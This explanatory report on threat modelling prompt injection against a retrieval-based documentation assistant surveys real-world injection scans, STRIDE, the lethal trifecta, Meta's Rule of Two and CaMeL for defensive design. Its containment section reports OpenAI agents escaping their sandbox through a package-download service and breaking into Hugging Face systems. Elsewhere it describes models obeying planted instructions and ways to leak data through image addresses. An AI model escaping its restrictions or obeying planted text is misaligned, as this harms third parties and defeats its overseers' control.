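Skill has no entry either, because it has become a poor way to tell attackers apart. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse of its models between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors were no longer distinguished from low-risk ones by technical skill but by orchestration, roughly how well they combine tools and steps. These actors were using AI to attack other targets, not attacking assistants, but the finding should still worry a team that is counting on its customers lacking the skill to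 attack its assistant.

### What real attackers have done

Much of what people know about attacks on assistants comes from researchers, who have different aims from criminals and more patience. MITRE ATLAS distinguishes research findings from real attacks by giving each technique a maturity label, as defined in its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident, though not necessarily successfully.

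*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 web archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. Checking the matches by hand left 12,075 real injections on 285 sites. Searches of two other services brought the total to about 15,400.

The sites' own operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the archive. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply and a platform publishes, such as job advertisements. Ordinary users wrote the remaining 1.8%, in comments and forum posts.

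That last figure depends on what one counts, because one operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages by changing a single setting. Counted by site, user comments were the source on 81 of the 285 sites, or 28%, which is less reassuring for a company with a forum. Injections in user comments most resemble a planted post in the example assistant's corpus. The operators' injections matter more for the fetching tool, and over half of those are in response headers, technical information that accompanies a page and that a program extracting its text would normally discard.

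The largest group of injections, 8,894, was meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce rubbish. About 4,100 instructed AI systems not to use the site's content, about 3,100 were traps to reveal whether a visitor was a bot, and some 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person. Only 13 were meant to extract data, but Khodayari and colleagues note that these were aimed chiefly at customer-support assistants, which are often closely connected to user data and internal systems.

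Most of them also failed. The researchers gave 13 models 100 of the injected pages in four formats and asked for summaries, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the model received the page as plain text, because the text no longer showed which parts the page had hidden from human readers. With small models it reached 8%. A RAG index usually stores plain text, so these figures are more relevant to a documentation assistant. In six runs the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. But the injections were mostly generic instructions that many sites had copied, so the test is weak evidence of how often an injection written for one particular assistant would succeed.

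Google reported similar results in April 2026 from its own search of the same archive. It found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to promote businesses, and a page that feeds AI readers an endless stream of text to waste their resources. That page would run up the example assistant's bill if the fetching tool had no size limit. Google found a few attempts at theft and destruction, but no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

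Unit 42 is more alarmed and says that attackers are actively using the technique. Its best evidence is a scam page it reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments, and contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad reviewer.

The two companies differ partly because they classify what they find differently. Unit 42 grades an injection by the harm it would do if it worked, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims in its data. Google also saw commands to delete files but judged them unlikely to succeed, and it attributed most of what it found to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Unit 42's grades are useful for scoring impact,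 but they don't measure how dangerous the people who write the injections are.

Evidence of criminal tooling is thin. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security firm Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither they nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections, but site operators were responsible for most of those. People copying a trick from each other's websites would produce the same pattern. Two other findings suggest tooling more strongly. The scam page's hidden prompts were labelled with the method each one used, and Google saw a promotional injection that an automated marketing tool seemed to have generated.

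All these searches look for text that addresses an AI or tells it to ignore its instructions, so they would miss a forum post that simply gives the wrong retention period for backups. Outsiders also can't search a company's tickets or wiki. Real attackers have certainly tried prompt injection on the open web, mostly crudely, but the published scans can't show how often anyone has tried it inside a private corpus. To find out, a company has to search its own documents or stage an attack. MITRE (2026) has been developing exercises for this purpose, and the initial scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

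### Guessing motives and reading access

Starting from the attacker works less well when a team has to guess what its attackers want. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions for AI hidden on websites, and most were not the work of the thieves and fraudsters a team would probably have guessed. The researchers could not tell what 2,632 of the injections were for, even though they could read the text, and a team that is only guessing has less evidence than they did. It is also likely to picture a dramatic enemy, such as a foreign intelligence service, and spend less time on the engineer who can read tickets by asking the assistant.

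A list of adversaries also goes out of date quickly. Suppose the example company decides to index the bug reports on its public code site, as the Zephyr Project does. Once the index updates, anyone with a free account on that site can write text that the assistant reads. Outsiders' motives are the same as before, but they no longer have to wait for someone to copy their text in. If the company reviews its threat model once a year, the table could be wrong for eleven months.

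Recording what people can do, and leaving out what they might want, answers both objections. Access, unlike motive, is a fact about the system. The forum's settings show who can post, the service account's permissions show what it can read, and the list of connectors shows which suppliers handle the text. Two engineers who disagree about a "yes" in the profile can log in and check. When someone connects a new data source, they must update the threat model by filling in the "can write to the corpus" column again before the source goes live.

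This loses some information. Google expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits, and predicts more and better attacks as AI systems become more valuable targets. A company that holds banks' tickets has more to fear than one that sells a recipe app, even if their assistants have identical profiles. The impact score captures most of that difference, because what attracts a thief to a target usually also makes the loss serious. It works less well for pranksters, who may choose a target because it is easy or famous.

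Permission lists can also omit people whose text reaches the assistant. For example, only staff can edit the wiki, but a support agent might copy in a ticket containing an error log that the customer found on a stranger's website. The stranger has then written part of the wiki without appearing on any list of accounts. To find such people, the team has to trace text from one system to the next.

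## Starting from the data flow: where text crosses a trust boundary

Teams that start from the data flow first draw a diagram of where text travels, then ask about losses and attackers. The diagram can include a stranger whose error log ends up in the wiki, but only if someone draws the arrow from the ticket to the wiki.

The best argument for starting from the data flow is that developers can all explain what their own code does with a piece of text, while few know how attackers think. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack recalls that the advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, who didn't like to admit it. He challenges security experts to think like a professional chef to show them how that feels. The engineers could follow a simple diagram, though, and a diagram of how data moves through software was a good place to look for attacks, since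 a great many of them involve that movement.

A diagram also makes omissions easier to see than a list does, because an arrow that leads nowhere looks wrong. *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using the STRIDE Approach* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a system that collects sales figures. The first draft of its diagram showed data going into the analysis database but nobody reading it. The customer hadn't mentioned any readers, but a database without them has no purpose, so the diagram was missing someone with access. In the example assistant, an arrow runs from the ticket tool to the ticket store. When the team asks who reads the tickets, it finds that the program that builds the index does.

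Shostack claims only that starting this way was useful for the problems Microsoft had, not that he has shown it to be the right way.

### Drawing the diagram and asking the questions

Circles in the diagram are processes, meaning code that runs. Pairs of parallel lines are stores, where data rests. Boxes are outside entities, such as people and other companies' systems. Arrows are the data flows between these elements. The team then adds dotted lines for the trust boundaries.

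Hernan and colleagues recommend drawing everything beyond a boundary as a plain box, because an attacker there doesn't have to use your software or follow your protocols. The example company might limit the length of questions in its website's chat window, but a visitor can send a request to the server without using the window, so the limit only works if the server enforces it too.

With the boundaries in place, the team works through the six threats whose initials spell STRIDE.

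| Threat | Question to ask where data crosses a boundary |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pass for another person or source? |
| Tampering | Can someone change data or code that they shouldn't be able to change? |
| Repudiation | Can someone do something and plausibly deny it? |
| Information disclosure | Can someone read what they have no right to read? |
| Denial of service | Can someone stop or slow the service for others? |
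| Elevation of privilege | Can someone gain abilities that nobody gave them? |

Microsoft's original procedure examines every element, not only the crossings. A process gets all six questions, a flow or a store gets those on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an outside entity gets those on spoofing and repudiation. Asking only at the crossings is quicker, but the results then depend on where the team draws the boundaries. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, draws eight boundaries and assumes that flows within each one are secure. If the example company made that assumption and drew a single boundary around its own servers, the team would not examine the flow of forum posts from the retriever to the prompt, because it lies inside that boundary. Hernan and colleagues would still give such internal flows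 some attention, though less, in case the team has misplaced the boundary.

### The four surfaces of the example assistant

The outside entities in the example assistant's diagram are the users with their browsers, the people who write the documents, and every website the fetching tool can reach. The stores are the four document sources and the index. The processes are the indexer, the retriever, the prompt builder, the model, and the tool runner, which is the ordinary code that carries out the model's requests. One trust boundary separates the company's servers from the internet. Another surrounds the prompt, and a third lies between the model and the tool runner.

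Text crosses these boundaries at four places in a conversation, which are the four attack surfaces.

| Surface | Who can put text there | What reads it next | What that reader may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User query | Anyone who visits the website | The retriever, then the model | The retriever may search all four sources. The model may answer and use both tools. |
| Retrieved document | Writers, staff, customers, anonymous visitors through the ticket tool, and anyone whose text these people copy in | The model | Answer and use both tools |
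| Tool calls | The model writes the request, and the owner of a fetched page writes the result | The tool runner reads the request, and the model reads the result | The tool runner may request any web address and open tickets. The model may answer and use the tools again. |
| Rendered output | The model, under the influence of everyone whose text is in the prompt | The browser, then the user | The browser may load images from any address. The user may click on a link or run a command. |

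Text from the first three surfaces reaches the same model, which has the same tools whether the text is an employee's question or a stranger's forum post.

### Ways in and ways out

Lecture slides from UT Austin describe every attack on an AI agent as an untrusted source paired with a dangerous sink, a place where the agent can change or disclose something. The slides credit this framing to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). In a diagram, the source is where the attacker's text enters and the sink is where the agent can cause harm.

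Text enters through the user query and retrieved documents, but tool calls let text both enter and leave. When the example assistant fetches a web page, the request leaves the company's servers, and the URL could contain a line from a customer's ticket. The page's text then enters the prompt. Text sent through the ticket tool can also return to the prompt later, because the company indexes its tickets for retrieval.

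Rendered output also crosses trust boundaries in both directions. The answer leaves the company's servers and enters the user's browser, which then requests any images in it. If the website also let raw HTML through, the browser might run a script with the user's login. A team will miss these risks if it treats the answer only as text to read. It also needs to check what its tools bring back, as well as what they send out.

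The example assistant has three entries to the prompt (questions, passages and tool results) and four exits (the text of the answer, image addresses, fetched addresses and new tickets), which makes 12 pairs of entry and exit. A cell in the threat model records the entry, but the damage depends largely on which exits the attacker can reach from it. If the website blocked images from outside addresses, three of the 12 pairs would disappear.

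### What teams leave off the diagram

A diagram that only follows one question from the user to the answer leaves out whatever happens before the question arrives or after the answer appears. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to model the system as it operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. It calls the steps that assemble the prompt "a first-class security boundary" and warns that AI systems often fail in the gaps between components.

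Document ingestion is easy to forget because it runs separately from user queries. The indexer may convert a web page to plain text, which makes hidden white-on-white sentences look like any others. It may also copy a restricted wiki page without its read permissions.

Conversation memory is another omission. To handle follow-up questions, an assistant has to put earlier turns back into the prompt, so an instruction from a page it fetched in the first turn can still be there in the fifth. Some assistants also remember things between conversations. Microsoft (2026) warns that cached memory can leak sensitive data and that attackers can poison it.

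Caching finished answers saves money but creates another way to bypass permissions. Suppose an employee asks how long the company keeps deleted backups, and the assistant answers from the internal wiki. If the cache matches questions only by their wording, the next anonymous visitor who asks the same thing gets the employee's answer. The cache can also keep serving an answer that a forum post made wrong, even after the post is removed.

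Logs belong on the diagram as both a target and a defence. Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* notes that they are almost always the remedy for repudiation, and that an attacker may therefore flood them with entries. Logs can also let data out, because if an engineer opens a logged conversation in a viewer that renders Markdown, the engineer's browser will request any image in it, just as the user's did.

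A diagram drawn by a language model can also have such gaps. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) describes a student who called a model's diagram "pretty good" even though the class had already discussed trust boundaries and the diagram had none.

### One crossing: from a forum post to the prompt

Suppose a customer writes on the forum that the company keeps deleted backups for 90 days, when the manual says 30. The next day another customer asks about deleted backups, and the post reaches the prompt along with the question. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a model summarises forum comments for one user and another user's comment makes it misbehave. The six questions apply as follows.

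The author of a forum post can easily spoof a trusted source by imitating the manual's style or signing the post as the support team. Someone reading the forum would see the account name, but the indexer may drop it when it cuts the page into passages. The prompt builder could label each passage with its source, but Ye and colleagues found that style influences a model more than role tags do, which suggests that a label may have little effect.

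*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) separates tampering with the prompt from tampering with what the system executes, because the attacker's data crosses a different boundary in each case and a different component handles it. The false figure of 90 days tampers with the prompt. If the post also caused the model to open a ticket, that would be tampering with execution, and the tool runner would be the place to stop it. The post's author can also edit it after a moderator has approved it, and the indexer will collect the new version.

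As for repudiation, the forum records which account wrote the post, so the author would find it hard to deny writing it. Proving that the post caused the wrong answer is harder, and requires the company to log which passages were in the prompt and their wording at the time.

The post is public and moving inwards, so no information is disclosed at this crossing. But the post may now be in the prompt next to another customer's ticket, and it could contain an instruction to put the ticket's text in an image address. The leak would occur at the rendered output, and a team that considered each crossing in isolation might never connect it to this one.

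Denial of service here means crowding the manual out of the prompt. If the retriever returns two passages and two posts match the question better than the manual does, it will return only the posts.

Elevation of privilege is the most serious threat. The author is allowed to post on a forum but not to give the assistant instructions. If the model follows an instruction in the post, the author can use both tools and whatever the service account has retrieved.

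### A checklist made for ordinary software

Ordinary software either checks the user's rights or it doesn't, so the question about elevation of privilege has a firm answer. For the forum post, the answer is a probability that changes with the wording and the model. Microsoft says older threat modelling doesn't carry over unchanged, partly because the same input can produce different outputs, so a team has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures. STRIDE's table of threats also reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues software updates, and Shostack suggested that other organisations might extend or replace it.

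Such a checklist can miss threats. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three threat modeling methods designed for AI to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The method based on STRIDE missed prompt injection, while the other two found it in all four processes examined. None of the three found improper output handling or excessive agency, OWASP's terms for trusting a model's output too much and giving a model too much power. In the example assistant, those problems affect the rendered output and the tool calls, so a team using any of these methods could have overlooked the points where text leaves the assistant. The trial covered only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which OWASP category. But all three methods used data-flow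 diagrams or something similar, which suggests that the gaps came from the lists of threats rather than the diagrams.

The amount of work is another problem. That system has 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 outside entities. Under Microsoft's original rules, the team would have to ask

10 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 27 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 166

questions. Shostack puts typical diagrams at between 10 and 150 elements, so one with 46 is not especially large. STRIDE doesn't rank the answers, and Shostack thought little of DREAD, the scoring scheme that Microsoft once added.

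One response is to redefine STRIDE's six categories and score each threat. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) redefine tampering as the poisoning of data or models and elevation of privilege as getting past a model's safety training, then multiply likelihood by impact. They tested this on a RAG chatbot that read customers' emails, and rated indirect prompt injection as critical, at 20 out of 25. After they stripped markup from retrieved text and put it between delimiters, the success rate of their 50 test attacks fell from 80% to 15%. This result, from one small model, supports the two defences more than the new definitions, since nobody modelled the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE. The new definitions also suit companies that train models better than those that run a documentation assistant. For example, tampering is illustrated by a backdoor in training data, which would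 not lead a team to consider forum posts as a source of attacks.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025) keeps the letters and gives each threat a severity score under CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The scores depend on the system. For example, an attack that wastes a model's tokens scored higher in one scenario than in the general case because the attacker didn't need special privileges in that scenario. A team therefore has to know who can reach the entries on its diagram before it can rank them.

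Shostack now keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds eight prompts for the parts that use a language model, including prompt injection, hallucination and over-reliance on the model. He sees no need to change the diagrams. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, he says a team can go through the prompts in under an hour, and argues that a team can't learn how its own architecture will fail from a general list of vulnerabilities. The over-reliance prompt at least directs a team to the exits that the three tested methods missed, but he gives no figures on how many threats teams find with the prompts.

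Microsoft's current guidance departs further from the method Microsoft made popular. Microsoft now advises teams to start with assets, then map the system, and rank threats by impact. It treats any boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default, so the forum post would rank near the top without anyone estimating how often a model would follow its instructions. Microsoft also aims to limit damage rather than enforce perfect behaviour. The diagram shows the need for a check between the index and the prompt, but no check there can be relied on to stop every planted instruction. The tool runner and the web page are ordinary software, so the company running the assistant can still decide how they handle the model's output.

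## Starting from failure: assume the model will be fooled

Suppose the forum post about deleted backups also contains an instruction, and the model obeys it. A team that starts from failure asks what the assistant could do next, instead of estimating how often the model would obey, which could take weeks.

This is now mainstream advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 list recommends designing the surrounding system to assume that attackers will eventually get the model to follow their instructions. The company should then limit what the model may do and where its output may go. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, said that security should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". OWASP also advises giving a model as few tools, functions and permissions as possible. The example assistant's ticket tool, for instance, should be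 able to open tickets but not edit or delete them.

### The case against relying on the model

David C lists three ways developers try to prevent prompt injection: detecting attempts, training models to put the developer's instructions first, and marking which text is data. He accepts that these techniques can reduce the risk, but warns that blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

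David C also sees a warning in the history of SQL injection, the database attack that parameterised queries fixed. Many websites came to depend on databases before most developers had dealt with the problem, and attacks peaked around 2010. It took a decade of leaks to bring better defaults. He fears that companies are now building language models into everything in the same way, and he doubts that this problem will ever be completely fixed.

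Experiments support him. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to fool 13 models with text planted in emails, web pages and code. They fooled every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have.

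Defences added to a model often look better in tests than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard, which blocked every standard attack on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini. When another model rewrote the attacks, using only feedback on which ones had worked, 28.0% got through. Some defences that restrict the assistant's actions held up better.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares the model to a program on a computer. Because any program might misbehave, the operating system checks each request to open a file or use the network and refuses those that break its rules. A similar check on a model's requests works the same way whether the cause is a planted instruction, a mistake or the model's own bad aims.

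### The confused deputy

The idea of a trusted program that works for the wrong person is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to the company's billing file, because it recorded how much computer time each user used. According to UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* slides, a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

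The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used its own authority on the user's behalf. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way.

The shared service account makes the example assistant a confused deputy. When an anonymous visitor asks about a bank's support ticket, the index checks only whether the service account may read the ticket, which it may, and never checks the visitor's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised, so security teams must verify whom an agent is acting for. A permission filter like Mintlify's would do this in the example assistant.

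The filter doesn't help when a support agent asks the question, because a planted forum post in the same prompt can make the model act with the agent's authority. Tymshare's programmers could have made the compiler keep the user's authority separate from its own, but a language model can't reliably distinguish whose instruction it is following, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

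He recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once a customer's forum post is in the prompt, the example assistant could do only what that customer can do. If the prompt contains tickets from two customers, the assistant could use little more than public material, since neither customer may read the other's tickets. A support agent could no longer ask it to compare the two tickets and then look for the cause on the internal wiki.

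### Two tests for a dangerous combination

Less drastic tests look for combinations of abilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a combination of three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an assistant has all three, an attacker who can get text in front of it can make it send them the private data. Willison finds the same combination in a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

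Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A**: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B**: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Willison's trifecta requires a way to send data out, while property C also includes changing something inside the company. If an attacker gets the assistant to open fifty false tickets, the Rule of Two covers the attack, but the trifecta doesn't because no data is stolen.

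Suppose a support agent asks the example assistant a question, and the retriever returns customers' tickets along with a planted forum post. The prompt now contains both private data and untrusted content, so the outcome depends on the ways data can leave the system.

| Version of the assistant | Remaining exits | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools | Fetched addresses, images, links, new tickets | Present | Broken |
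| Fetching tool only | Fetched addresses, images, links | Present | Broken |
| Ticket tool only | Images, links, new tickets | Present | Broken |
| Neither tool | Images, links | Present | Broken |
| Ticket tool only, no outside images or links | New tickets | Absent if no outsider can read the new tickets | Broken, because a new ticket changes state |
| Neither tool, no outside images or links | None | Absent | Kept |

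Taking away both tools is not enough, because the rendered answer still has exits of its own.

The table assumes that the person asking is innocent. If an anonymous visitor is the attacker, the answer can leak private data to them, and even the last version fails both tests. In that case, the company has to keep private data out of the conversation, which it can do with a permission filter that admits only public material. The assistant can then keep both tools without breaking the Rule of Two, as long as the fetching tool can't reach the company's internal servers. Anonymous visitors, the least trusted users, can therefore have the most tools. Signed-in customers would still have their own tickets in the prompt, so they need the same restrictions as staff.

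Meta allows an agent to move from one pair of properties to another during a session. When a customer pastes a link to an error report, the assistant could fetch the page first, then switch off fetching and outside images before it searches the customer's tickets. Instructions on the page would still be in the prompt, but the assistant would have no way to send the ticket data out.

The simplest safeguard for the ticket tool is a button that the user must press before a ticket opens. But people approve things carelessly. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* on a test by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers used its coding tool. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. A user of the documentation assistant would see far fewer requests and might read them more carefully,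 but the company shouldn't rely on that.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A more ambitious design lets an assistant keep all three abilities but hides untrusted text from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed a version in 2023 that uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and stores its results under labels such as "summary 1". The privileged model can pass these labels along without seeing the results.

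Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich found a flaw in this design and built CaMeL (2025) to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the flaw with a user who wants to send Bob a document and has Bob's email address in some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes can't add a step to the task, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

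In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before either model reads any untrusted text. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and tags every value. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. In Bob's case, the tags show that the address came from an untrusted source, so the interpreter can refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

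With this design, a support agent could ask the example assistant to summarise a ticket about a failed restore and open a follow-up. The plan would have three steps: find the ticket, have the quarantined model summarise it, and open a new ticket with the summary. If the old ticket contained an instruction to send its text to a web address, the text would not be sent, because the plan has no step that fetches a page, but the instruction could still corrupt the summary.

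According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's developers reported that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests mostly confirm the protection but show greater drawbacks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but almost all of that gain came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for that model might do better. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest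 models.

They also ran CaMeL without any policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw let four attacks through and completed 59. CaMeL ran through an adapter in that comparison, which may account for some of the difference.

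Much of the difficulty with CaMeL comes from planning before seeing any data. Mintlify's assistant reads one page and then decides which to open next, but a CaMeL plan has to provide for every possibility in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write plans with many branches for agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still influence which branch they took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

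False data is a problem for CaMeL in general. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with data instead of giving instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with the two-model split alone and 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies. A strict mode that also tracks indirect influences reduced the success rate to zero, but writing complete policies is much harder for a real system than for a benchmark.

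The protection can also end when data passes to another system. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that text one agent had treated as data could become part of the next agent's instructions. If the example company used a second AI agent to sort new tickets, a corrupted summary could reach that agent as part of its instructions. Their extended version of CaMeL sends data between agents through a separate channel, and no attack in their tests got past it.

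The example company may not need anything so elaborate. Most questions about documentation require only a search and an answer, so the model that reads the passages doesn't need tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper whose recommended designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction matters little for a program that explains a manual, though it would seriously limit a general assistant.

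### Wrong answers, lost functions and rare attacks

Containment does little to prevent wrong answers. Even without tools, private data or outside images, the assistant can repeat the forum post's false retention period. Meta says that the Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it counts among the "lower consequence" results of prompt injection. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting from June 2026, limits outgoing requests. Willison welcomes it because it blocks data theft without relying on a model's judgement, but OpenAI warns that a planted instruction can still make an answer inaccurate.

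At the example company, a week of false answers about backups scores 4 out of 5 for impact, so "lower consequence" is wrong there, though it may be right for an email assistant. Even without a tool for running commands, the assistant can cause harm by displaying a harmful command from a planted post, because a trusting customer may run it.

Defenders of containment can reply that they never meant it to work alone, and Meta calls its rule a supplement to other security principles. They could also extend containment to answers by having ordinary code take critical facts, such as retention periods, only from the manual. That would work for a short list of facts, but not for every question a customer might ask.

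Another complaint is that containment removes useful functions. Customers like being able to paste a link to an error report, and the forum often has answers that the manual lacks. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when a user tells an agent to do whatever some document says, but people want agents partly so that they can delegate in this way. A company can limit the loss by removing an ability from only some sessions, as with the fetching tool. David C argues more bluntly that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

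Containment can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make requests for them. They used it to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no outside attacker was involved. The paper argues that the restrictions failed because they left an indirect route open, and that engineers can find and close such routes. The example company might also have an indirect route. If its ticket system automatically loads link previews, opening a ticket can send a request to an outside address even after the company has removed the fetching tool.

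The hardest objection for a team that wants to rank its risks is that containment treats an attack that works once in a thousand tries like one that always works. Willison's answer is that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

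1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001, this comes to 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants didn't run out of attacks that worked. An attacker who plants a post doesn't have to repeat the attack, because every question that retrieves the post is another try.

The formula probably overstates the danger of a single post because the tries aren't independent. A model that ignores its instruction for one reader will often ignore it for the next. An attacker who keeps rewording the post may also give the company some warning. David C advises logging failed tool calls because they can reveal someone still refining an attack.

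Models are also getting harder to fool. Willison reports that a company hired by Anthropic tried 720 attacks on Anthropic's coding tool in July 2026, with three recent models and an automatic check on the agent's actions, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which is high for a service that handles thousands of conversations a day. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that the check could catch a malicious software package whose installation instructions look normal.

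When a safeguard is easy to add, an attack's success rate hardly affects the decision to add it. Blocking outside images takes the example company little work and stops every planted instruction from leaking data through them, whether the instruction would work once in a thousand tries or every time. The success rate matters more for false answers, because the company has no equally simple way to block them. If a planted retention period reaches one reader in a thousand, the support team may have a single angry customer, but if it reaches everyone who asks, many customers could lose their backups.

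## How easily a planted document is retrieved and obeyed

A planted forum post about deleted backups changes an answer only if three things happen. The indexer has to take the post in, the retriever has to return it for the question a customer actually asks, and the model has to act on it. If *E*, *R* and *A* stand for these events, the chance that the attack works on a given question is

P(success) = P(*E*) × P(*R* | *E*) × P(*A* | *E*, *R*)

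The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to the posts that got through the earlier stages. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the product of these probabilities behaves.

| Situation | Enters the index | Retriever returns it | Model acts on it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are easy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Retrieval is hard | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 3% |
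| The model is hard to fool | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 2% |
| All three are fairly hard | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% |

If one condition is hard to meet, the success rate stays low even when the other two are easy. A team can't take the rate for each condition from a different experiment, because wording that helps at one stage may hurt at another. For example, a post that only repeats the customer's question would match it very well but contain nothing that could change the model's answer. Many experiments measure one condition and assume the others are met, which explains much of the disagreement about how easy the attack is.

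### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early test. The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. The attacker can only add five texts to the document collection for each question, and can't read the collection or query the model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever.

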